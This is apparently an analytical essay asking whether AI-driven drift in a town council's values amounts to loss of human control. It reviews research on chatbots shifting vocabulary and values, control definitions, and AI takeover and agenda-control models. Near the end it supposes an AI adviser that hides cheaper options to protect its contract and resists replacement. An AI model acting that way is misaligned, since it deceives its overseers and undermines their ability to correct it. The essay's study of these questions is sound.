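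The same team asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without one. Those who only consulted it wrote essays much like those of people without one. Participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so those without a firm view may have relied on it most. The heavy users also said that their essays were less in their own voice, which suggests that the essays had changed more than the writers' views had.

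Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They chose papers with one human-written review and one that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability, and their scores averaged a point higher. This finding is the closest to the council's situation, because an institution began to apply different standards while its reviewers kept their formal authority. That could happen without any reviewer changing their mind, and in principle the conference could reverse it by getting people to write their own reviews.

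Speech is better evidence than writing of a change in people, because nobody pastes text into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, science and technology podcasts were using "delve", a word characteristic of ChatGPT, about 44 per cent more than the researchers estimated they would have without it. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 noticed anything about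 the chatbot's vocabulary.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker effect in a smaller set of podcasts. AI-associated words rose moderately overall, while their synonyms did not. But of the 20 words they could track, only five rose significantly, and two fell significantly. They leave open whether AI was the cause.

These studies do show people changing in a common direction, but only in vocabulary, and some of the change reversed. "Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then the press had made it known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained elevated. A change in how people rank their duties would be harder to spot than the spread of an unusual verb.

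In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured value priorities directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

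All three chatbots moved people towards personal interests and away from social ones. Compared with the readers, chatbot users shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from six-point ratings. This difference almost vanished on the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice became more alike, though with 50 people in each group they could have missed it.

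The result fits the second kind of change in the example of the three members, except that it did not last. A temporary shift could still matter if a council's members consulted a chatbot before every vote and the shift came back each time. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether it would come back. Putting personal interests first also differs from putting present residents before future ones.

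*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) both found that when researchers instruct a chatbot to shift people's moral judgements, the direction of the shift depends on the instructions. This is evidence that someone could use these systems to influence moral judgements on purpose. The culture argument concerns drift that nobody intends, and none of these studies shows a lasting, unintended shift in what a population values.

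### The verdict on the council

Kulveit and colleagues have reason not to accept the members' sincere votes as proof that the town governs itself. They doubt that even direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, partly because it could leave the state more exposed to a culture that had drifted. On their argument, the council has lost control in the broad sense, because the townspeople no longer have much influence over the ideas that shape their goals.

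This verdict holds only if AI systems did much to spread the new view of the council's duty, and if that view would have lost ground had residents been able to learn it only from one another. Comparing the town with similar ones that still relied on human editors and local gossip would help test this. If those towns had cut flood defence just as deeply, the culture argument would not explain the change.

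If the town had debated its duties before it turned to the ratings, the council would not be at fault under Christiano's argument. It could still be at fault under the culture argument, because residents might have taken both sides of the debate from media that AI systems had already filtered. The culture argument is therefore harsher and harder to refute, so it needs independent evidence about where the residents' arguments came from. The studies so far support a shift in vocabulary and a brief change in priorities, which is much less than a ten-year change in what a town thinks it owes its future residents.

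If the diagnosis is right, the council could not easily act on it. It might restrict AI-curated news or pay for human reporters, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that manages culture gains power over how its citizens understand the world. In this town, the people using that power would have standards that had already changed.

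## The argument that losing the ability to set goals is losing control

Unlike the arguments about proxies and culture, Chin and colleagues' argument starts with an exact definition of control. People are in control when they can set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever people do, and buying a lottery ticket does not give someone control over whether it wins.

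This definition of losing control is broader than some official ones. It covers people who fail to get what they aim for and people who become unable to decide what to aim for.

### What being in control requires

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, drawing partly on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. First, people must be able to keep setting goals and to replace those that fail. A tourist stuck in traffic can save her holiday by booking a later flight, but if she refuses to change her plan she may lose the whole trip. Second, people need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, as when a thermostat reads the temperature and switches on the heating. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks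 this capacity, and in practice so does a powerful one whose owner never lets it run at full power. Fourth, lower goals must serve higher ones, so a delivery company loses control of its deliveries if a driver decides to keep the parcels.

The council seems to meet most of these requirements. Members learn about the flood risk from the river survey and vote every year, officials carry out the votes, and the town has money for an embankment. The council's weakness may resemble that of the heater held below full power. If members no longer seriously consider spending the money on an embankment, the town is less able to withstand a flood even though its budget is the same.

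The requirement that lower goals serve higher ones assumes a hierarchy. Operational goals, such as resurfacing a particular street this spring, are at the bottom. Tactical and strategic goals are above them, and ideals are at the top, explaining why the rest are worth pursuing. The council's ideal at the start might have been a town that is good to live in for this generation and the next. Chin and colleagues accept that people set strategic goals based on beliefs and values they may never have consciously chosen. Control therefore can't require people to have chosen their values from scratch.

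They also write the definition as a function. If g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it, f(g, s) is "yes". Someone is in control of a particular goal if she has a system available for which the function gives "yes", and is in control generally if she only ever sets goals and chooses systems for which it does. After ten years, the council's goal is a town whose streets and events please its residents, and its staff and budget reliably achieve this, so the function gives "yes". How the council came to want this is not an input to the function, so any objection to its changed values has to rest on the requirements about resetting goals and serving higher ones.

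### Who has control, and how much

Chin and colleagues think nobody ever has complete control. People can lose control of a lower goal and still keep control of a higher one. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive on time, although the same skid could end in a fatal crash.

The answer also depends on whose control is in question. In the invented town, the members control the budget. Residents who still want the embankment have little control, but losing votes is an ordinary part of self-government. The firm that sells the adviser controls how it drafts, but may want only a renewed contract from the town.

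Several parties can lose control at once, and Chin and colleagues think the AI market makes this more likely. They cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one company could affect many organisations at the same time. Similarly, a slant in a widely used model could move the priorities of a hundred councils in one direction without the councils or the company choosing it.

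### How AI could disturb goal-setting

AI can also help people set goals. A navigation system that detects a closed road and suggests another route helps the driver revise her plan. A budget adviser might find a cheaper embankment design that makes flood defence affordable again.

Chin and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could do the opposite. An outage could stop a board from meeting. A tool could lead people to greatly overestimate what they can achieve, so that they set goals out of their reach. An organisation might be reluctant to adopt new goals because it has spent so much on a system built around its old ones.

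Changed values come closest to what Chin and colleagues call goal shift, the gradual change of a person's or group's priorities. Their main example is someone who watches extreme content online, then quits his job and joins an extremist group. Another is a research community that moves from publishing good research to publishing as many papers as possible. In their account, someone can keep control over a goal that is no longer desirable, but loses control if the new goal is unattainable or defeats a higher one. The recruit has lost control if he still wants a fair and peaceful society and the group makes that less likely, even if he achieves everything he now sets out to do.

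A person whose goals drift in this way may not notice, because the drift can feel like an authentic change of preference. Chin and colleagues mention a 19-year-old who went to the British Queen's residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill her, after an AI companion had urged him on. The case is evidence that a chatbot can encourage a goal, but it does not establish that the chatbot created the goal or that the plan defeated some higher goal he still held.

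Chin and colleagues warn that organisations can drift in a similar way when they use AI for strategic planning, because these systems typically pursue short-term proxies such as revenue or market share. People also tend to defer to a machine after long use, and it may take years to discover that a strategic goal was a mistake. Chin and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems might help to set operational goals, with human checks, but should supply only analysis for higher-level goals. By that rule, the council's adviser could help choose which streets to repair first, but should not have drafted the split between street repairs and flood defence.

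Humanity has no central authority and no stated objectives. Its goals emerge from culture, markets and the dealings of billions of people. Chin and colleagues treat control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. They argue that many small and often sensible decisions to delegate could erode this capacity, in extreme cases permanently. They also point to growing support for the idea that AI should succeed humanity. People who sincerely adopted that goal would have set it themselves and might well achieve it, but afterwards there might be no humans left to revise it.

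### Counting who decides

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tried to measure how AI erodes people's collective capacity to decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

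The model has three mechanisms. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Suppose the invented council has five members and decides by simple majority.

| Change | Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Of these, made up only of people |
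|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 members | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Disenfranchisement: the council automates two seats away | 3 members | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI enfranchisement: two AI systems gain a vote | 5 members, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Agenda control: an AI system selects the options | 5 members | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Controlling the agenda doesn't change the figures if we count only votes on the drafts that reach the members. But if we count choices among all possible budgets, an AI system with the sole power to put a budget to the vote would belong to every minimal coalition. The council's adviser has less power than that because members can send a draft back, though they rarely do.

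In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest mechanism because people never hear of the options that an AI system excludes. He expects that losing control this way could feel like relief, as decisions seem to get easier. One of his warning signs is that people override AI recommendations less often.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux thinks people might be unable to leave such a state, because the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to govern, and removing the systems would be costly and complex.

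A change in what people want does not by itself alter any of the three measures. A coalition is decisive if its agreement settles the matter, whatever its members agree on. The council could have the same ten minimal coalitions in its tenth year as in its first. The override rate is ambiguous because it would fall if members had become careless, if the adviser had improved, or if members' values had moved towards the adviser's drafts. RAND's approach is therefore better at detecting a change in who decides than a change in the standards they use.

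### Power over what people want

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems seek and gain substantial power, and asks what people would then lose. He distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the training regime with the team's consent, and for its benefit, has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, which is a broader meaning than in the RAND model.

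The council fits none of these well. It can dismiss the adviser, its residents live comfortably, and its members' votes settle the budget. In a footnote, Bales considers AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

The footnote cites the political theorist Steven Lukes, who describes three dimensions of power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they have no grievance to raise. The third is the hardest to observe. Nobody in the town loses a vote on the embankment or has a proposal blocked, because nobody wants to propose it. If Lukes is right, the lack of complaint is weak evidence that nobody has exercised power over the town.

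A change in people's preferences is not evidence that somebody has power over them. Bales describes this kind of power as bringing another person's preferences into line with your interests, which implies that whoever holds it has interests in the matter. A road-building firm that adjusted the local news to make residents care more about their streets would hold such power. The owner of a feed that favours whatever keeps people watching gains viewing time but has no stake in the town's flood policy. It seems wrong to say that this owner has power over that policy, even if the feed changed it.

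People could still lose influence without anyone gaining it. Bales notes that many AI systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity even if none of them aimed to. Chin and colleagues go further: in their account, people can lose control through disruption alone. Lukes's idea is therefore most useful when the change serves somebody's interests, while the definition of control as the ability to set and achieve goals also covers drift that serves no one in particular.

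### Is the category too wide?

Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. Their examples of misaligned goals include a married couple who drift apart and a chef who salts a dish that an assistant has already salted. They also say that people have attributed many of humanity's goals to a divine order, and that religions dominated much of human history. If everything from an oversalted meal to a change of faith can involve a loss of control, we learn little from the label about whether AI has made things worse.

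Others define loss of control more narrowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts only permanent losses. It rates how much influence people have at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and separately estimates the probability that they will keep or recover it. The council might score low on current influence over flood policy but have a high probability of recovering it, since an election could reverse the budget. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat AI-related failures of social and political institutions as a separate class of risk from existential loss-of-control scenarios.

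Chin and colleagues can reply that their category is meant to be wide, because anyone who uses it must also say who has lost control, of which goal and at what level. The oversalted meal is a small operational failure, whereas a town that can no longer revise its ideals has lost control of its highest-level goals. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on those details rather than on the label. To show that AI makes a difference, they would need evidence that it shifts high-level goals faster, in more places at once or less reversibly than preachers and newspapers did.

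### Which goals are the higher ones?

A more serious difficulty is that the test of whether a new goal defeats a higher one works only while the higher goal stays the same. Suppose the council's budget changes first, because members follow the adviser's drafts, and its ideals change to match only later. As before, x is spending on immediate services, y is spending on slow ones, and w is the weight on x, which rises from 1 to 2 as the town's values change. The shortfall is the best score any budget could reach minus the score of the budget the council passes.

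| Stage | w in the town's ideals | Budget (x and y) | Shortfall by current ideals | Shortfall by original ideals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget moves first | 1 | 9 and 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ideals begin to follow | 1.5 | 10 and 0 | 0.26 | 1.31 |
| Ideals have caught up | 2 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 1.31 |

If the council is judged by its current ideals, it loses some control and then regains all of it, even though it never restores any money to the embankment. A change of values therefore counts as a loss of control only while it is unfinished. This is awkward for an account that is supposed to cover people who can no longer set their own goals.

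The original ideals could serve as a fixed standard. Chin and colleagues advise individuals to write down their goals before using AI extensively, and to review them from time to time without AI. Such a record would have shown the council the shortfall of 1.31. But the shortfall would be the same if the town had changed its mind after careful debate, and if every such change counted as a loss of control, people could not learn without losing control.

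Another option is to add the ideal that the town should decide for itself what it stands for. Boudreaux comes close to this when he describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue all their other values. A drift that nobody decided on would violate this ideal even if the town's other goals were all consistent. But the town may have stopped caring about this ideal too, and few towns have ever chosen their ideals so deliberately.

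Requiring that people can reset their goals is a better answer, because it depends on what the council would do in other circumstances and needs no fixed list of higher goals. Suppose a flood kills people in a neighbouring town. If members would then seriously reconsider the embankment, they can still reset their goals, whatever they prefer today. If the option would never reach them, or they would dismiss it regardless of the evidence, they can't reset their goals. But people with firm principles also refuse to reopen some questions, and we don't usually say they have lost control.

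### The verdict on the council

The members control this year's budget. Whether they ever lost control of the town's higher goals depends partly on the order of events. If they passed a budget of 9 and 1 while still believing in a town for both generations, they had already lost some control in the broad sense. If their ideals changed first, the budget didn't conflict with what they believed.

After ten years the conflict has gone, and on this account, whether the council has lost control depends on whether it could still reset its goals. Members can still do so formally, but the adviser has proposed the split every year, and most of what they hear about the town comes through curated news. They could test this by asking officials to draft an even budget without the adviser, make the best case for it, and debate it in public. If members then rejected it for reasons they could defend, this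 account would give little reason to say they had lost control. If nobody could write such a draft, or nobody would put it on the agenda, the council would have lost most of its control over the town's goals, even though no one else had gained it.

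## The argument that changed values are not lost control

Under a broad definition of control, people in a town can lose control even if they are content and officials carry out every order they give. Critics of such definitions would reserve "loss of control" for AI systems that escape or undermine human control. They think a society whose values have changed has a different problem, or none. Several arguments support this position, and each can be accepted without the others.

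### What the official definitions cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain it only with enormous effort or losses, if at all. Such a scenario requires systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The council's AI adviser drafts budgets when asked and would stop on the day the town ended its contract.

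The report lists persuasion among the relevant abilities. An AI system would be undermining officials' control if it talked them out of switching it off, but not if it used the same skill to change their minds about flood defence and they could still switch it off.

Other definitions also focus on the AI system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state. Judging by Chin and colleagues' summary, developers' safety frameworks are similar. Meta's covers failures in its ability to understand and oversee its models, and Google DeepMind's covers models that could undermine human control. xAI measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users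 what they want to hear, but treats it as something that might make loss of control worse.

Official usage is less uniform than this suggests. In a footnote, the International AI Safety Report limits its section on loss of control to "active" scenarios, as opposed to "passive" ones, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the report's previous edition drew the same distinction and named competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as reasons people might hand over decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition. Anyone who appeals to official definitions therefore has to accept that some of them include losses of control in which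 no AI escapes.

The passive form would cover council members who passed the adviser's drafts without reading them, but it is much less clear that it covers members who read every page and agreed. If the town dismissed the adviser after ten years and the members wrote the next budget themselves, they would still give everything to street repairs and events, even though they no longer relied on AI for the decision.

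The International AI Safety Report discusses influence on people's values mainly under "risks to human autonomy". It describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which includes being able to set goals that reflect one's own values, and those values must not result from manipulation or deception. This is close to the definition of control as the ability to set and achieve goals. The argument from definitions therefore settles less than it seems to, because two people could agree on every fact about the town, and on how bad its situation was, while one called it lost autonomy and the other lost control.

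### Every generation's values came from somewhere

Schools, markets, religions and newspapers shaped the values of earlier generations, who mostly did not choose these influences. The economist Robin Hanson, who argues that cultures are already drifting, uses this history to answer people who fear AI systems with strange values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. He adds that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

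Hanson extends the point to AI systems themselves, which he calls "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that nobody can tell from an AI system's training what goals it will have once it is powerful. Hanson objects that, by this reasoning, we would have to condemn any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones.

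The people whose values change in the town are human, and neglecting an embankment is well within the normal range of human behaviour. A common reply to Hanson, that biology holds human values within limits that AI systems need not share, therefore does not answer him here. The members may not even have changed at the deepest level. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange between Hanson and a speaker called Katja, who would not mind coming to like different foods as long as she still valued having food she likes. Similarly, the members may still want to serve the town well and have changed only their view of whom that includes.

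Ben Garfinkel, in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, doubts that humanity has ever had control of its future to lose. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, that states should grow more complex, or that slavery should become common. As long as competition or random drift is strong, he argues, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He also thinks that values mostly followed technology and economics in such changes, rather than driving them. A commenter counters that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel accepts that such differences in values can matter and last, but expects technology to explain more over very long periods.

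These arguments show that a change in values is not enough to establish a loss of control, but some changes in values could still be one. When a conqueror closes a people's schools and raises their children in a new religion, many of us would say that those people have lost control of something important, however often this has happened in history.

Hanson himself worries about cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures stay workable only if they have enough variety among them, and enough pressure against bad customs, to keep up with the rate of change. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, a single culture shared by the world's elites has replaced most of that variety. Wealth and peace have weakened the pressure, and activists push for large changes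 that have little to do with what helps a culture survive. Hanson thinks that falling fertility is the most plausible result so far and that civilisation might decline.

Hanson worries about values that fail to sustain the people who hold them, whether or not those values resemble ours. He suggests that culture once moved people away from a natural focus on the present, and that they may now be returning to it. The council has shifted its focus to the present in this way. By his standard it could be in serious trouble, though so could a town with no AI.

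### How AI influence might differ from schools and print

The most obvious difference is speed. Hanson replies that cultural change without AI would be fast too, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events people live through. This is a reasonable answer about distant descendants but a poor one for the council, because rivers flood and embankments decay at the same rate however quickly opinions change. A town that takes a century to lose interest in flood defence will probably see a flood in that time, but one that takes ten years may not.

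AI systems can also respond to each person. A printed book doesn't change in response to its reader, but a feed can record what held someone's attention and change what it shows next. Preachers and door-to-door salesmen have always adjusted to their listeners, but each could speak to only a few at a time.

Earlier towns also had more varied influences, including competing newspapers, several churches and teachers who disagreed with one another. If most towns now rely on the same few AI companies, none may have a neighbour that has done things differently. Hanson's own account of drift gives a reason to take this loss of variety seriously.

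All three are differences of degree, so they do not show that AI influence differs in kind from older media. A large enough difference of degree could still matter to a town that has to prepare for floods. Weaker dependence on human hosts would be a better candidate for a difference in kind, but it matters little here because the council's votes still depend on what people value.

### Whether a parent is a fair comparison

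We don't usually think a child has lost control of her life because her parents taught her to be honest. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett uses parenthood to defend a tolerant attitude to AI systems. He would be happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values. In the council's case, AI systems would instead have the parents' role of shaping values.

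Carlsmith examines Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, and a later essay in the same series discusses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which distinguishes teaching from conditioning. Lewis compares a traditional teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, because the teacher passes on a standard that he also has to obey. Lewis's "conditioners" are more like poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The conditioners have far more power over later generations than any parent has had, and they think no standard binds them. Carlsmith thinks the book is wrong about many things, and its argument relies on Lewis's belief in an objective morality. But even someone who doubts that morality is objective can see the difference between a father who tells his son that courage is good because he believes it and one who says so because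 a brave son would be useful.

A company that tunes a news feed for viewing time is not much like the bird-keeper or the bird. It is not passing on a belief about what a town owes its future residents, and it has no plans for the residents that depend on what they think about embankments. Unlike a parent, it also does not have to live with the result. Parents usually care what kind of adult their child becomes and notice when something has gone wrong.

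The comparison with parents also suits some of the townspeople better than others. A child has to get her first values from somebody, so her parents are not replacing values she already held. Several council members, however, had voted for the embankment before the adviser arrived, so a closer comparison for them would be with an advertiser or a newspaper. Many countries already restrict what advertisers may do to adults. The comparison with parents is fairer for voters who grew up during the ten years, since their values would have come from outside in any case.

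### Which values were the town's own?

Anyone who says the council has lost its real values has to identify those values. The obvious choice seems to be the values it held when the adviser arrived, though those had a history too. Suppose that 40 years earlier the town had cared much more about immediate services than slow ones. Then a flood killed several residents, the local newspaper campaigned for an embankment, and the town came to weigh the two equally. The table shows scores for three budgets under the formula used earlier, w√x + (2 − w)√y, where w is the weight on immediate services (x) and 2 − w is the weight on slow ones (y).

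| Whose values | Budget of 5 and 5 | Budget of 9 and 1 | Budget of 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town 40 years earlier (w = 1.5) | 4.47 | 5.00 | 4.74 |
| The town when the adviser arrived (w = 1) | 4.47 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| The town ten years later (w = 2) | 4.47 | 6.00 | 6.32 |

Judged by the oldest values in the table, the present budget of 10 and 0 is better than the even split. A campaigner who wanted to restore the town's true priorities would have to explain why those are the priorities people held after the newspaper's campaign rather than before it. Without that explanation, loyalty to the values of ten years ago may just be attachment to the familiar. Barnett similarly calls the attempt to privilege "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

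Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument about the ancient Greeks. Most people today are glad the Greeks did not manage to make later generations more Greek, so perhaps we should not try to control our descendants' values either. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad that the process that produced them did not steer them toward different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we had not interfered. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had not made us more like them. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have been glad it ended if someone had explained to him why it was wrong.

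In the town's case, we can learn little from the members' satisfaction with their current values, or from their past satisfaction with their earlier ones. A more useful test is whether the members of ten years ago would have accepted the change after hearing the reasons for it. This test starts from the earlier values but does not assume that they were correct or free of outside influence.

The campaigner can also say that the town's later priorities are better informed than its older ones because the town formed them after seeing what a flood does. That is a good reason to prefer them, but it depends on how the town came to hold them, and it would not apply if the newspaper had invented the deaths. The missing baseline is therefore a strong objection to treating the values of a particular date as the true ones, but a weak objection to comparing the ways in which values change.

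### One term for adverts and escaped systems

Engineers and lawmakers need categories they can act on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control because that definition covers only catastrophic cases, which need a different kind and speed of response. The paper's whole framework is based on the difference between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible.

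The remedies also differ. If an AI system has escaped, people can try to cut off its computing power, withdraw its permissions and isolate the machines it runs on. Switching off the town's feed and its adviser would be easy but would leave the members' values as they were. The town would need things like public debate, better local reporting or new members, which a company's security team can't provide. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI place duties on developers to deal with loss-of-control risks, so a wider meaning of "loss of control" could also change what companies have to do by law.

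A definition of lost control that includes changed values is also hard to apply. *What failure looks like* concedes that in the short term a gradual loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. A regulator who had to act on every such case would be regulating most of politics. *My modal tale of AI doom looks something like the following* notes that preventing many forms of value drift might require brainwashing or limits on what adults may say, so a government that classed changed values as lost control could claim emergency powers over speech.

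Narrow definitions can be imprecise too. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* calls loss of control "poorly defined to date" and thinks it covers a "very wide spectrum". According to the study, a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards is technically a case of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology handles this range by grading warnings from 0 to 5, and supporters of a broad definition could grade their cases too.

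Separate names are still better for incident response, because the two problems require such different tools. But separating them could leave no one responsible for changed values. The International AI Safety Report leaves passive loss of control out of its main section and covers similar scenarios only "partly" under autonomy. If funding and legal duties apply only to the narrow meaning of "loss of control", lawmakers would need to name changed values as a separate problem and provide for it.

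### Catastrophe without loss of control

People who deny that changed values amount to lost control can still think the outcome is bad. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and dystopias that people can never leave. He sorts these dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world they have, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes it on everyone else. In a "desired dystopia", most people want the world they have.

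Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that never recognises some serious injustice and one where people replace themselves with machines that, unknown to them, cannot feel anything. Such a world could be terrible even if its people had set their own goals and achieved them. This fits Garfinkel's distinction between whether an outcome will be worse and whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

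However, the idea of a desired dystopia is hard to reconcile with the argument from the missing baseline. To call a world terrible when nearly everyone in it approves of it, we need a standard other than their approval. Someone who argues that no set of values has a special claim can't easily supply that standard. The best candidate may be suffering that people fail to notice, since it is bad for those who suffer, whatever the majority thinks.

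Ord's dystopias are also permanent, so if people born later came to reject the world they inherited, they would be unable to change it and would lack control even in the ordinary sense. A desired dystopia might therefore leave later generations with a severe loss of control even if the generation that chose it lost none. One reply to Garfinkel's post makes a related point: humanity might never have controlled its future and still lose the potential to do so. If Shulman is right that people would use better AI to reverse the damage, the town's drift would not last long enough to belong in Ord's classification.

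### The verdict on the council

By the narrow definition, the council has not lost control. The adviser and the news systems do what their operators expect, and the town could easily stop using them. If the next flood kills people, the council will have governed badly, as many councils did before AI. Residents could blame the members and vote them out.

The verdict would change if the adviser had hidden cheaper embankment designs to protect its contract and then resisted attempts to replace it. It might also change if the town had handed over so much work that no official could prepare a budget without the system. That would be the passive form of lost control, whatever the members thought of the embankment.

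The weakness of this position is that the town counts as in control whether it debated its duties to future residents or its views simply drifted, because it can dismiss its adviser either way. This narrow definition is sensible for deciding when to shut down an AI system, but it doesn't show whether the residents have been governing themselves.

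## The argument that it depends on how the values were changed

The narrow definition of lost control makes no distinction between a town that debated its duties to future residents and one whose views simply drifted. According to the historical view of autonomy, or self-rule, only the town that drifted has lost control, because its values changed in a way that bypassed its people's judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts governing oneself with being directed by considerations and desires simply imposed from outside. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart. Most of these philosophers wrote about individuals, and many were asking who deserves praise or blame, so their tests need some adapting before they can be applied to a council.

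### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person acts freely if she wants to do something and also wants that desire to be the one that moves her. How she came to have these desires does not matter under his test. His standard case is a drug addict who craves the drug but wishes he did not, so the craving moves him against his will. Another addict, who is glad to have the craving, takes the drug freely.

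The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls such accounts "structuralist" because they depend only on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. The council easily meets their standard, since a member who funds street repairs is happy to be moved by concern for present residents. A member would fail it if she funded the repairs only to keep her seat and wished she were braver.

The usual objection is that manipulation can produce the right structure. In Cyr's example, someone does something terrible after others brainwash him into thinking it is the best thing to do. His desires may fit together perfectly, but he does not seem free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Wolf's and John Martin Fischer's accounts of free action also have trouble with such cases. Frankfurt accepted the consequence, holding that if the desires really are the person's, how he came to have them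 makes no difference to his responsibility. His view is less odd than it sounds, since nobody can trace most of their values to a source they chose.

### Values that arrive without judgement

Alfred Mele challenged this position with a well-known thought experiment. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented but finds other things more fulfilling and works only as much as she must. Their dean has psychologists work out which values drive Ann, and neuroscientists then implant those values in Beth without her knowledge. Beth now works like Ann and approves of doing so. If Frankfurt's test is right, the two women are equally self-governing, which many people find hard to believe.

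The new values need not be bad. In another of Mele's cases, Pat and Paul both have the values of a devoted parent, but Paul has his because he was manipulated. When Paul takes out a loan for his daughter's first year at college, many readers think he deserves no credit for it.

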